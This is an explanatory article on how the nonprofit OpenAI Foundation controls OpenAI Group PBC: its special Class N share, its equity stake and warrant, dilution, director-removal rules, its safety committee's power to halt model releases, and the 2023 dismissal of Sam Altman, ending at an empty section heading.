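# How the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI and can stop its model releases

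## How OpenAI came to have a nonprofit parent and a for-profit company

OpenAI, the American artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT, has two main legal entities. OpenAI Group PBC (the company) builds and sells the models and has outside investors. Its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation (the Foundation), appoints the company's directors. A committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model. The stated mission of both entities is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous software that does most economically valuable work better than people do.

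OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit arm in 2019. In December 2024 it proposed ending the nonprofit's control of that arm, but it dropped the plan five months later, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The present arrangement dates from October 2025.

### The legal terms

A nonprofit corporation has directors but no owners. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, explains that it may earn money and even own a business, but its directors cannot take a share of the earnings. It has a purpose instead of owners, and its founders write that purpose into its certificate of incorporation. The purpose is charitable if it serves the public rather than particular people. OpenAI's certificate commits the nonprofit to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and rules out "the private gain of any person".

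Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to serve an interest other than their own. The duty includes loyalty, which means not self-dealing or serving a rival interest, and care, which means getting the facts and deliberating properly. In an ordinary corporation, directors owe this duty to the corporation and its stockholders. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* with OpenAI (2025), which cleared the way for the present structure, the Foundation's directors owe the duty to the Foundation, its mission and the public.

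Stockholders can sue directors who they think have betrayed them. A charity has no stockholders, and its beneficiaries are usually too many and too scattered to sue, so state law makes the attorney general responsible for holding its directors to account. In Delaware, where OpenAI's founders incorporated the nonprofit, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general also has a say because the nonprofit operates and holds charitable assets there.

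A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. Its directors must balance that benefit against the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of other people the business affects, but how they do so is largely up to them. Only stockholders can sue over that balance, and the newsletter Obsolete reported in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* (2025) that legal scholars could not find one case in which a court had held a Delaware PBC liable for neglecting its mission. The legal form alone therefore binds OpenAI's company rather loosely, and most of the constraint has to come from the nonprofit above it and the terms the two states negotiated.

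Ebrahim noticed that OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 no longer had the word "safely" in its mission statement, and he took this as a sign that profit now ranks above safety. The filing is weak evidence for that, because OpenAI was already using the current wording in 2019, and the certificate of incorporation, not the tax filing, sets the purpose that directors must serve. He argues more convincingly that a mission that doesn't explicitly mention safety makes it harder to hold the two boards accountable for it.

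### From laboratory to capped-profit company

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015. *Introducing OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2015) described a nonprofit research company that would work for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founders had in mind Google, which answered to shareholders and owned DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory. Earlier that year Altman had suggested a project whose technology would belong to the world "via some sort of nonprofit", while the people working on it would earn what they might at a startup.

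Donors pledged $1 billion. They gave about $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk, according to *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024). This funding seemed workable at first because the founders thought progress depended mainly on the ideas of top researchers and less on huge computing clusters.

By 2019 OpenAI estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, far more than it could raise in gifts. Investors would want a return, and a nonprofit has no shares to sell them. In March 2019 OpenAI announced *OpenAI LP*, a for-profit partnership controlled by the nonprofit, with a cap on what investors and employees could earn (OpenAI, 2019). The cap for the first round of investors was 100 times their investment. Someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. Microsoft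 invested $1 billion later that year, outside the first round. Fortune (2019) reported at the time that OpenAI would not disclose Microsoft's cap, so later statements that it was also 100 times are doubtful.

The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership directly. Every investor and employee signed papers accepting that the duty to OpenAI's Charter (its published statement of principles) came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial interest in the partnership, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. When a limited liability company later replaced the partnership, its operating agreement provided that the duty to the mission and the Charter would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". OpenAI also reserved the governance of AGI for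 the nonprofit, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI.

Altman told Congress in May 2023 that these features would keep OpenAI focused on its long-term mission. Six months later, the nonprofit's board used its control to dismiss him, then took him back within days. Investors reportedly grew wary of a structure that allowed this.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

New investors had doubts about OpenAI's structure, so they tied their funding to changing it. In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless it became a more traditional business, with ordinary shares and no caps on profit. In March 2025 it agreed to a $40 billion round led by the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank, and it had to finish restructuring by the end of the year to receive the full amount, according to Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California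 AG*.

OpenAI published its plan between those two rounds, on 27 December 2024. It argued that competitors were investing hundreds of billions of dollars, and that at that scale investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". The for-profit arm would become a PBC and run the business. The nonprofit would swap its existing interest for shares in the PBC, at a value that independent financial advisers would determine, and would hire staff to do charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI also complained that the existing structure did not let its board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission, but the plan's opponents saw that restriction as the purpose of the structure.

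Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on AI policy, objected almost at once. He feared that a well-funded charity alongside the PBC would leave the PBC free to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). The fullest objection came in April 2025, in an open letter to both attorneys general from Not For Private Gain (2025), a group of lawyers, AI researchers, nonprofit representatives and nine former OpenAI employees. The group argued from the certificate of incorporation that the nonprofit's purpose is to make AGI go well for humanity, and that building AGI is only one means to that end. It said control over one of the world's leading AI developers serves this purpose better than any sum of money could, so directors who gave up control would breach their duty even if they got a fair price.

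The letter's other main argument was that the plan would weaken enforcement. At the time, an attorney general could act against the nonprofit's directors if they put profit ahead of the public. Under the plan, the people in charge of the technology would owe the public no such duty. Only stockholders could sue them, and stockholders have a strong financial reason to want more weight given to returns.

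Two weeks earlier, a coalition of more than 50 California nonprofits and community groups had petitioned the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, mainly to ensure that the nonprofit received full market value for whatever it gave up. California regulators had required something similar in 1992, when they made the nonprofit health plan Health Net give 80% of its equity to a charitable foundation as it became a for-profit insurer. A high enough price would largely meet the coalition's complaint, but would not address the one in Not For Private Gain.

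The consumer group Public Citizen was more pessimistic than either. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that the combined OpenAI enterprises had clearly been functioning as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023, whatever control the nonprofit held on paper. If that is right, preserving the nonprofit's formal powers achieves less than it seems to, and their effect depends on how the directors use them.

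OpenAI answered that its plan would strengthen the nonprofit. A spokesperson told Goldman that the new company would resemble the rival AI developers Anthropic and xAI, both PBCs, but unlike them would support a nonprofit. This reply is about money and does not address the argument about control.

### The reversal and the settlement

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. In *Evolving OpenAI's structure*, OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice described the same events as "engagement and prompting" by Bonta and by Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, who had opened her review in October 2024. Both offices could have sued, and because investors had set deadlines, even a lawsuit that OpenAI won might have cost it billions.

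OpenAI still planned to turn its for-profit arm into a PBC and remove the caps on profit. Altman told employees that the caps had made sense when it looked as if one AGI effort might dominate, but made less sense with many strong competitors.

OpenAI argued that its structure made it harder to raise money. Ten days after the reversal, its lawyers sent Bonta a *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), in which they accused the California coalition of "serious misconceptions". According to Obsolete, which obtained the letter, they also wrote that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent rounds because of the structure. Obsolete contrasted this with an earlier Bloomberg report that investors had offered more money than the October 2024 round could take. Both could be true, since a $6.6 billion round can fill up while other investors stay away, and filling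 it shows little about whether OpenAI could raise hundreds of billions. The investors' contracts are better evidence. They support OpenAI's case for removing the profit caps, but they are much weaker evidence that it needed to end nonprofit control. SoftBank's finance chief said after the reversal that from SoftBank's perspective "nothing has really changed", and SoftBank completed its investment that December with the nonprofit still in control.

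Critics thought SoftBank was calm because the nonprofit's proposed control was now weak enough for investors to accept. The old operating agreement required the for-profit arm to put the mission first. Directors of a PBC would have to balance the mission against other interests, including shareholders' financial interests, and the nonprofit's power to dismiss them would not change that legal duty. Not For Private Gain proposed that the new company's charter require it to put the mission first.

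The attorneys general obtained a narrower version of this. OpenAI signed the memorandum with California on 27 October 2025, and Jennings issued a statement of no objection, with largely parallel conditions, the next day. Under both, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security matters. On other matters, they balance the mission with those interests. Bonta told Fortune that his office would not oppose the plan in court. OpenAI completed the restructuring, which it calls the recapitalization, on 28 October. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Bret Taylor (2025), the chair of the board, wrote that the talks had led to several changes that made OpenAI better.

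The table below compares the three structures. It draws mainly on the comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

| | 2019–2025 | December 2024 proposal | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the company? | The nonprofit's board, directly | The company's own board, with the nonprofit as a minority stockholder | A company board that the Foundation appoints; a Foundation committee can block actions on safety and security |
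| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No; directors would balance the two | Yes in safety and security matters; otherwise directors balance the two |
| What does the nonprofit own? | About 2% of the equity (2023 reports) and all profits above the caps | Shares worth about $30 billion (press reports); nothing from above the old caps | 26% of the stock, worth about $130 billion at closing, and a warrant (a right to more shares later); nothing from above the old caps |

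Not For Private Gain is a party to the dispute, and its account of the 2024 proposal is too harsh on one point. It wrote that OpenAI had not committed to making the mission the PBC's public benefit, but the December 2024 announcement named OpenAI's mission as that benefit. The main contrasts in the table do not depend on this point. The group considered the outcome a substantial improvement on the proposal but still contrary to the charitable mission. It regretted, among other things, that the nonprofit had lost its right to govern AGI. Microsoft's licence used to exclude AGI, but the company now has access to OpenAI's models, including AGI, through 2032.

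### Who sits above whom today

No one owns the Foundation. It has eleven directors, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the first year under the new structure. The two attorneys general supervise the Foundation.

The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board, not the company's. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board and the committee in September 2026. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

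The Foundation alone appoints the members of the company's board, which is one level down. Kolter and Christiano serve only on the Foundation's board, and the other nine directors serve on both. They include Taylor, Altman and the two newest arrivals from business, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY. Dina (2026) reported the bankers' appointments in July in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*. The company's board oversees its management, which Altman leads as chief executive, so he sits on the board that supervises him and on the Foundation's board, which appoints it.

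Investors hold most of the stock but appoint no directors. The power to appoint directors goes with a separate class of stock, Class N, and the Foundation holds all of it. When the recapitalization closed, Microsoft had about 27% of the company, and employees, former employees and other investors had 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The public may also become shareholders, since OpenAI filed confidential paperwork in June 2026 for a possible stock market listing, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Ebrahim infers from the Foundation's 26% that the nonprofit gave up nearly three-quarters of its control, which would follow if votes for directors went with OpenAI's ordinary shares, as they do in most companies.

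## The Foundation's shares and warrant, and the incentives they create

Votes for OpenAI's directors go with Class N stock, so someone who bought every ordinary share that the Foundation does not own would hold about three-quarters of the company but could not appoint a director. The Foundation's 26% stake is an investment, and its size determines how much of the company's value belongs to the Foundation and how much the Foundation stands to lose if its safety committee holds back a profitable model.

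### What the stake is worth

When the recapitalization closed in October 2025, investors valued the company at about $500 billion, which made the Foundation's 26% stake worth about $130 billion. By the end of that year, its shares were worth about $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares another $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The $167 billion total comes from a tax filing obtained by The New York Times, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). That total makes the Foundation the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of the Gates Foundation and Harvard. Nearly all of this wealth is on paper, because the Foundation has to sell shares before it can spend the money, and the shares do not trade on a stock exchange.

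The company's audited accounts for 2025, which leaked in June 2026, don't show whether $26.8 billion is the right value for the share rights. Quartz (2026) reported that the accounts include a $41.55 billion loss from changes in the value of "convertible interests and warrant liability". That figure combines several items, which may or may not include the Foundation's warrant.

Some critics think 26% was too little in exchange for the nonprofit's old claim on profits above the caps. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, considered that claim most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. He thought a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this properly, because the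 answer depends on how likely the company was to earn more than the caps allowed, and OpenAI never disclosed the details of the caps then in force, according to Not For Private Gain.

The Foundation's incentives depend more on the kind of asset it holds than on whether the price was fair. Its earlier right to profits above the caps would have paid out only if OpenAI became enormously profitable. Ordinary shares gain or lose value whenever the company's prospects change, so the Foundation now has a direct interest in how the business does from year to year.

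### How new shares dilute the stake

When a company sells new shares, existing shareholders who don't buy any end up with a smaller percentage. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion by selling new shares at a valuation of $852 billion (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round*, 2026). Without the new money, the company was worth $730 billion. If the Foundation held 26% before the sale and bought nothing, it now has 26% × 730/852, or about 22.3%.

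The Foundation's holding was still worth about $190 billion, which is both 26% of $730 billion and 22.3% of $852 billion. But the Foundation gave up part of its claim on future growth.

The actual percentage may be a little higher for now, because $35 billion of the $50 billion that Amazon agreed to invest depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. If OpenAI has not yet issued shares for that $35 billion, the Foundation has about 23.2%. An ownership table that an investor posted online in April gave 25.8%, according to Parameter, but the table seems to be a reconstruction from public filings and private share sales, and 25.8% would mean that the round hardly diluted the Foundation. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) put the stake at close to $200 billion. That fits 22% or 23% better than 25.8%, which would be worth about $220 billion. OpenAI gives percentages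 only as of the closing in October 2025.

| | Value of the company | Foundation's share | Value of its shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $500 billion | 26% | $130 billion |
| End of 2025 | about $540 billion (if the share was still 26%) | no figure published | $140.2 billion, plus $26.8 billion in share rights |
| After the 2026 round | $852 billion | 22–23% (calculated) | about $190 billion (calculated) |

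The Foundation's percentage of OpenAI is likely to fall further. Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI has not decided when to list on the stock market. Companies usually sell new shares when they list. OpenAI has also proposed that several AI companies each give the federal government a 5% stake. Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI has not said where its own 5% would come from. If the company issued new shares, every holder's percentage would shrink by a twentieth, and the Foundation's would fall from 22.3% to about 21.2%. If the Foundation gave the whole 5% from its own shares, its stake would fall to about 17.3% and the other investors' percentages would not change.

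None of this affects Class N stock. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to issue more of it or to create any other stock with the right to vote for directors.

Dilution weakens the Foundation's control in one small way. Stockholders can remove a limited number of directors each year by a two-thirds vote, and Not For Private Gain counts the Foundation's large block of ordinary shares as a protection against abuse of that power. If all ordinary shares count equally and the Foundation opposes a removal, holders of about 90% of the other shares must support the removal when the Foundation has a 26% stake, and about 86% when it has a 22.3% stake.

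### How the warrant works

The Foundation's warrant lets it buy shares at a price fixed in advance. It lasts 15 years, until autumn 2040. If the share price has risen more than tenfold by then, the Foundation will receive what OpenAI calls "significant additional equity". OpenAI has not said how many shares that means.

Not For Private Gain described the warrant's condition as a tenfold rise in the share price within 15 years, which would let the Foundation collect after a brief spike. According to OpenAI, the condition depends on the price when the warrant expires. In that case, if the shares rose twelvefold by 2035 but fell to eight times their starting price by 2040, the Foundation would get nothing from the warrant.

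For the price to rise tenfold over 15 years, it must grow by about 16.6% a year, which means doubling roughly every four and a half years.

The warrant depends on the price of one share, which can grow much more slowly than the value of the whole company. Between the recapitalization and the 2026 funding round, the company's valuation rose by 70%, from $500 billion to $852 billion, but $122 billion of the increase was the new investors' money. If the company issued no other shares in between, the share price rose by 46%, in line with the increase from $500 billion to $730 billion, the valuation without the new money. If OpenAI doubled its number of shares by 2040, the company would have to be worth more than $10 trillion, not $5 trillion, before the warrant paid anything.

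Above the threshold, the payout increases with the price. Suppose a share cost $1 at the start and the warrant covers 100 shares at $10 each. These numbers are invented, and the real contract may work somewhat differently. At a final price of $9.90, the warrant is worthless. At $12.50, the Foundation gains $2.50 per share, or $250 in total, which is the value of 20 shares. At $20, it gains $1,000, which is the value of 50 shares.

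The tax filing gives a rough minimum for the warrant's size. A right to buy a share can't be worth more than the share itself. If the $26.8 billion in share rights is all warrant, and the filing used the same share price for both figures, the warrant must cover at least 19% as many shares as the Foundation already owned, or about 5% of the company. The true number is probably a good deal higher, because a right that pays only after a tenfold rise should be worth much less than a share.

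### What a delay would cost the Foundation

Suppose the Safety and Security Committee holds back a new model, and investors respond by cutting OpenAI's $500 billion valuation by 1%, or $5 billion. The Foundation's 26% stake would lose $1.3 billion. At the 2026 valuation, with a stake of 22.3%, it would lose about $1.9 billion. The 1% is only an assumption. A two-week delay might not affect the valuation at all, while a long delay that let a competitor take OpenAI's customers could lower it much more.

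Not For Private Gain argued that the warrant's tenfold target gives the Foundation a reason to favor speed when caution might serve the public better, and that this could bias the committee's decisions about releasing models. The incentive is real, but a single delay has little effect on a share price in 2040. If the shares were on course to rise exactly tenfold, a delay that put the company permanently a month behind would leave them at about 9.87 times their starting price, and the warrant would pay nothing. But holding back one model for a month rarely sets a company back by a month permanently, and nobody can know in 2026 that the final price will be so close to the threshold. The warrant gives the Foundation more reason to worry about a lasting slowdown, such as a policy of waiting for stronger evidence of safety before every release. It also rewards taking risks, because the Foundation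 gains from every dollar above the threshold and loses nothing more on the warrant however far the price falls below it.

The ordinary shares create a more immediate pressure, because they can lose value the week a delay becomes public.

The Foundation's shares can also lose value after an accident, which sometimes gives it a financial reason to be cautious. If a model release caused a disaster that cut the value of a $500 billion company by 10%, the Foundation would lose $13 billion. On financial grounds alone, it should accept a delay that would certainly cost it $1.3 billion if the delay removed a risk of such a disaster greater than one in ten.

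That calculation leaves out most of the harm the committee is there to prevent. The share price reflects harm to others only when it hurts the company too, through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. If a model helped someone cause $100 billion of damage and the company lost only $5 billion in value, the Foundation's shares would fall by the same $1.3 billion as in the delay. A committee that based its decisions on the value of the Foundation's stake would be too willing to take risks that fall mainly on other people.

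### Whether charity and law remove the bias

OpenAI presents the link between the company's success and the Foundation's wealth as a strength. Taylor wrote that the more the company succeeds, the more the Foundation's stake will be worth, and that the Foundation will spend the money on philanthropy, starting with a $25 billion commitment to health and to making society more resilient to AI. Directors may not keep any of the proceeds, so the stake does not create the usual kind of conflict of interest, in which someone betrays a duty to get rich. Directors' personal investments are a separate issue.

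Even a conscientious director can have this bias. A director who believes that $1.3 billion could pay for new medical treatments has an honorable reason to want the model released. That reason may be harder to resist than a selfish one because the director wouldn't be ashamed of it.

The legal reply is the rule that only the mission counts in safety and security decisions. The Foundation is itself a stockholder, so on a plain reading the value of its shares should not count either. But the first reply complicates this. If the Foundation's spending advances the mission, as Taylor says it does, a director could argue that a delay which shrinks the Foundation's wealth also harms the mission. The rule would work better here if it explicitly excluded the Foundation's own returns from safety decisions, though directors would still know roughly what a delay costs.

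The Foundation's grantmaking so far makes the charitable argument for speed look weak. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025, or 0.02% of its year-end assets. In March 2026 it said it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year, and by early December it had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, IT之家 reported. US law requires private foundations to distribute about 5% of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion on assets of $167 billion. The rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation because, despite its name, it is not legally a private foundation, The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2026) explained.

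The Foundation spends less than 1% of its wealth a year, so it would not have to cancel a grant if its shares fell by 1%. At that rate, it could delay many releases before anyone it funds would notice. This would change if it began to spend heavily. It gave no timetable when it committed $25 billion, but it will almost certainly have to sell shares to pay that much, and the price it gets will then affect its programs.

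The warrant's timing also fits poorly with OpenAI's case for the new structure. Taylor wrote that the recapitalization gives the nonprofit "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". But the warrant pays nothing until 2040, and Not For Private Gain cites a recent interview in which Altman said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is even roughly right, the warrant will not fund any of the Foundation's work before AGI, but the incentive it creates will apply that whole time.

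The Foundation could weaken the incentive by selling ordinary shares and investing the money elsewhere, while keeping its Class N stock. If it sold half of its ordinary shares, a delay that cut the company's value by 1% would cost the Foundation half as much. A stock market listing would make such sales much easier, but until the Foundation sold, the listing would make the pressure more visible, because the share price would react to each delay within hours of the news.

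## The power to appoint and remove the company's directors

The Foundation would keep control of the company's board even if it sold its ordinary shares, as Bracy warned investors in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026). The company's certificate of incorporation and the California memorandum set out the rules for that control.

### What Class N stock does

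A certificate of incorporation creates a company and sets out the rights that come with each kind of share. Delaware approved OpenAI's on 28 October 2025, according to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. The certificate authorizes 17,870,000,001 shares of common stock and about 5.5 billion shares of preferred stock. The one extra share in the common stock total is probably the Class N stock, which Bracy describes as a single special share.

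To fill a seat on the company's board, the Foundation's directors vote on a candidate, and the Foundation then uses its power as holder of the Class N stock to appoint that person. Under paragraph 2 of the memorandum with the California Attorney General, the Foundation's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors. Most of the company's directors must be independent of the company's management.

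The idea of special voting rights for the nonprofit started as a defense against a takeover. In February 2025, Elon Musk and other investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI then considered giving the nonprofit's board special voting rights, which could help it fend off hostile bids and overrule other investors, according to Fortune (2025). At the time, OpenAI still planned to end the nonprofit's control of the company.

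This origin supports one of the critics' complaints. Public Citizen objected that the arrangement would shield the company from the accountability to shareholders that public companies normally have. Not For Private Gain argued more narrowly that if most of the Foundation's directors are loyal mainly to the company, their power over its board mostly protects them from large investors such as Microsoft. Class N stock keeps investors from choosing the company's board, but it does nothing to make the Foundation's directors, who do choose it, care about the mission.

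### Who can remove a director

The Foundation can replace the company's directors at any time, according to OpenAI, and needs only a vote of its own board to do it. The memorandum applies the word "sole" to appointing directors but not to removing them. Under Article V of the certificate, stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than one-third of the board in any twelve months. Transformer described replacing directors as a power that the Foundation alone holds, which is a common misreading.

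The company's board has nine members, so stockholders could remove three in a year. To remove five, which is a majority, they would have to win two votes a year apart. The Foundation, not the stockholders, would choose the replacements each time.

If investors wanted to remove a director who kept siding with caution, and the Foundation voted its 26% against removal, they would need about 90% of the remaining votes to reach the required two-thirds of all votes. When the recapitalization closed, the other investors could not have reached two-thirds without Microsoft, which held 27%. Even with Microsoft's votes, they would have needed about 84% of the remaining 47%.

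The threshold falls as the Foundation's stake shrinks:

| Foundation's share of the votes | Share of the other votes needed to remove a director |
|---|---|
| 26% (October 2025) | 90% |
| 22.3% (calculated, after the 2026 funding round) | 86% |
| 20% (if OpenAI then sold new shares equal to about a tenth of the enlarged company) | 83% |
| 11% (if the Foundation sold half of its 22.3%) | 75% |
| 0% (if it sold everything) | 67% |

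The last two rows show that selling shares to reduce the Foundation's financial interest in fast releases would also make it easier for investors to remove directors who supported a delay.

These figures assume that every share has one vote. The certificate creates several classes and series of stock, which need not have equal votes. Not For Private Gain, which cites the certificate, treats the Foundation's ordinary shares as votes it could use against a removal, so the assumption looks safe for those shares, but it is less certain for the investors' shares. If investors' shares amounting to a fifth of the company had no vote, the Foundation's 26% would become 32.5% of the votes, and the other voters would have to be almost unanimous for a removal to pass. If preferred stock carried extra votes, the Foundation would have a smaller share of the votes and a removal would be easier.

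It also matters whether the rule requires two-thirds of all shares or two-thirds of the shares voted. If it requires two-thirds of all shares, abstaining has the same effect as voting no. With the Foundation at 22.3% and opposed, a removal would then fail if only 85% of the other shares voted, even if every one of those votes was in favor.

Not For Private Gain warns that investors could remove directors they think too devoted to the mission, and it argues that any such power weakens the Foundation's control. The effect is small at these thresholds, because nearly all the large investors would have to agree to remove a director, and the Foundation would then appoint the successor.

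### Six decisions that need the Foundation's approval

The right to appoint directors would be fragile if the company could create new voting stock or sell its business to another company. Paragraph 7 of the memorandum therefore lists six things that the company cannot do without the Foundation's prior written approval:

- change its corporate governance guidelines
- change the article of its certificate that states the mission
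- sell its material assets or go through a "deemed liquidation event", which usually means a merger or a sale of the company
- issue more Class N stock
- issue or create other stock that can vote in the election of directors
- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that harms the Foundation disproportionately as the holder of Class N stock

The rule on new voting stock has an exception for Class B common stock. The company may authorize more of it, and issue it to pay for acquisitions, without asking the Foundation. Class B stock can probably vote on directors in some circumstances, perhaps if the Foundation gives up its Class N stock, because otherwise the exception would be pointless. Class B stock does not threaten the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors while the Foundation holds Class N stock. But if Class B shares count in removal votes, the company could gradually reduce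 the Foundation's weight in those votes by using the shares to buy other businesses.

The last item on the list covers only changes that hurt the Foundation's rights as a stockholder more than other stockholders' rights. A new bylaw that was bad for the mission but didn't affect those rights would not need approval under it.

None of the six actions concerns the running of the business. The company can train a model, release it, set its safety budget or replace its chief executive without written approval under paragraph 7. Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public sign that the company had taken any of the six actions without approval. This is weak evidence of compliance, because the Foundation does not have to publish its approvals and outsiders would have trouble spotting a breach.

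### How the power reaches a release decision

The Foundation appoints the company's directors, who choose and supervise the chief executive, Sam Altman. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model and recommends safeguards. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Altman or someone standing in for him then decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

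The Foundation's power over appointments doesn't let it order a delay to a release. If the Foundation's directors thought a model due for release next week was too dangerous, they could ask the company's board to overrule Altman. If the board refused, they could replace some of its members and ask again, but the model might be out before the new directors met. The Safety and Security Committee's separate power to halt a release avoids this problem.

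The power to appoint directors has more influence over the longer run, because directors who care about safety are more likely to choose a chief executive who does. But bylaws adopted in October 2025, during the restructuring, make the chief executive harder to dismiss by requiring two-thirds of the company's nonemployee directors to agree. Shopifreaks (2026) reported this, citing an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk in his lawsuit against Altman. Before the restructuring, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough.

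Schizer calculated in May 2026 that Altman needed the support of only two other directors to keep his job. Two more people have joined the board since, so it now has eight nonemployee directors. Six of them must vote to dismiss him, so any three can block his dismissal.

The Foundation could get around the two-thirds rule by replacing the company directors who support Altman with people willing to dismiss him. If the Foundation's own board decides by simple majority, this would take six of its eleven members. If two of those six were Kolter and Christiano, who have no seat on the company's board, only four of the eight nonemployee directors would have to favor his dismissal, instead of six. But those four would have to remove fellow company directors, which is a much more hostile step than voting against a chief executive.

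### The dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

The nonprofit's directors have used their power over the chief executive once, under the old structure, when the for-profit arm had no separate board they had to go through. Bylaws from 2016 let a majority of the nonprofit's directors add or remove board members, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*.

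The board's six members were Altman, Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, according to Fan and Nguyen in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology. Altman and Brockman took no part in the decision, so the other four all had to agree.

On 17 November 2023, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he was fired, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), which retells the journalist Karen Hao's book on OpenAI. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no details. Brockman chaired the board but did not know about the meeting. The other directors also removed him from the board, and he resigned from the company, Fortune (2023) reported.

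The Economist thought at the time that the directors might have been worried about safety. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns, according to Stokel-Walker. Testimony in Musk's lawsuit is consistent with that finding. Sutskever said he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, and she described a wider pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Trust and safety are hard to separate here, because directors who don't know about a launch can't judge its safety.

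The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. She tried to rehire Altman and Brockman, so the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to anyone who wanted to follow him. Most of OpenAI's employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board brought Altman back and resigned. Sutskever signed it, and Murati was the first to sign, although she had earlier told the board about problems with Altman's management.

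Four days after the dismissal, the board agreed to take Altman back. Most of the directors who had voted against him left, but D'Angelo stayed and now sits on the boards of both the Foundation and the company.

The directors' legal power to remove Altman was never in doubt. Investors had no vote, and no court reversed the decision. But if most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with hardly any employees. The Harvard Law Review's *Developments in the Law* credits Microsoft and "an irreplaceable labor force" with Altman's return, and suggests that OpenAI may already have moved far from its original commitments.

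The episode is good evidence that employees can defeat a board that dismisses a popular chief executive without explaining why, but weaker evidence of how they would act in a dispute over a dangerous model. A board that could show employees alarming test results might keep many of them on its side, and some would probably have raised concerns themselves.

### What has changed in law since 2023

The 2025 restructuring made Altman harder to dismiss. Dismissing him now requires a two-thirds vote of the nonemployee directors on the company's board, and the Foundation can force his dismissal only by changing that board's membership. Investors, who had no vote on directors in 2023, can now remove a few of them.

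The Foundation's directors also have less need to dismiss anyone, because their safety committee can halt a release without removing the chief executive. Agreements with two states confirm this written power. Employees are much less likely to resign over a delay of a few weeks than over the loss of a leader they want to keep. But if the committee blocked an important model for a year, employees and investors, who are still free to take their work and money elsewhere, might react much as they did in 2023.

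### How the Foundation could give up control

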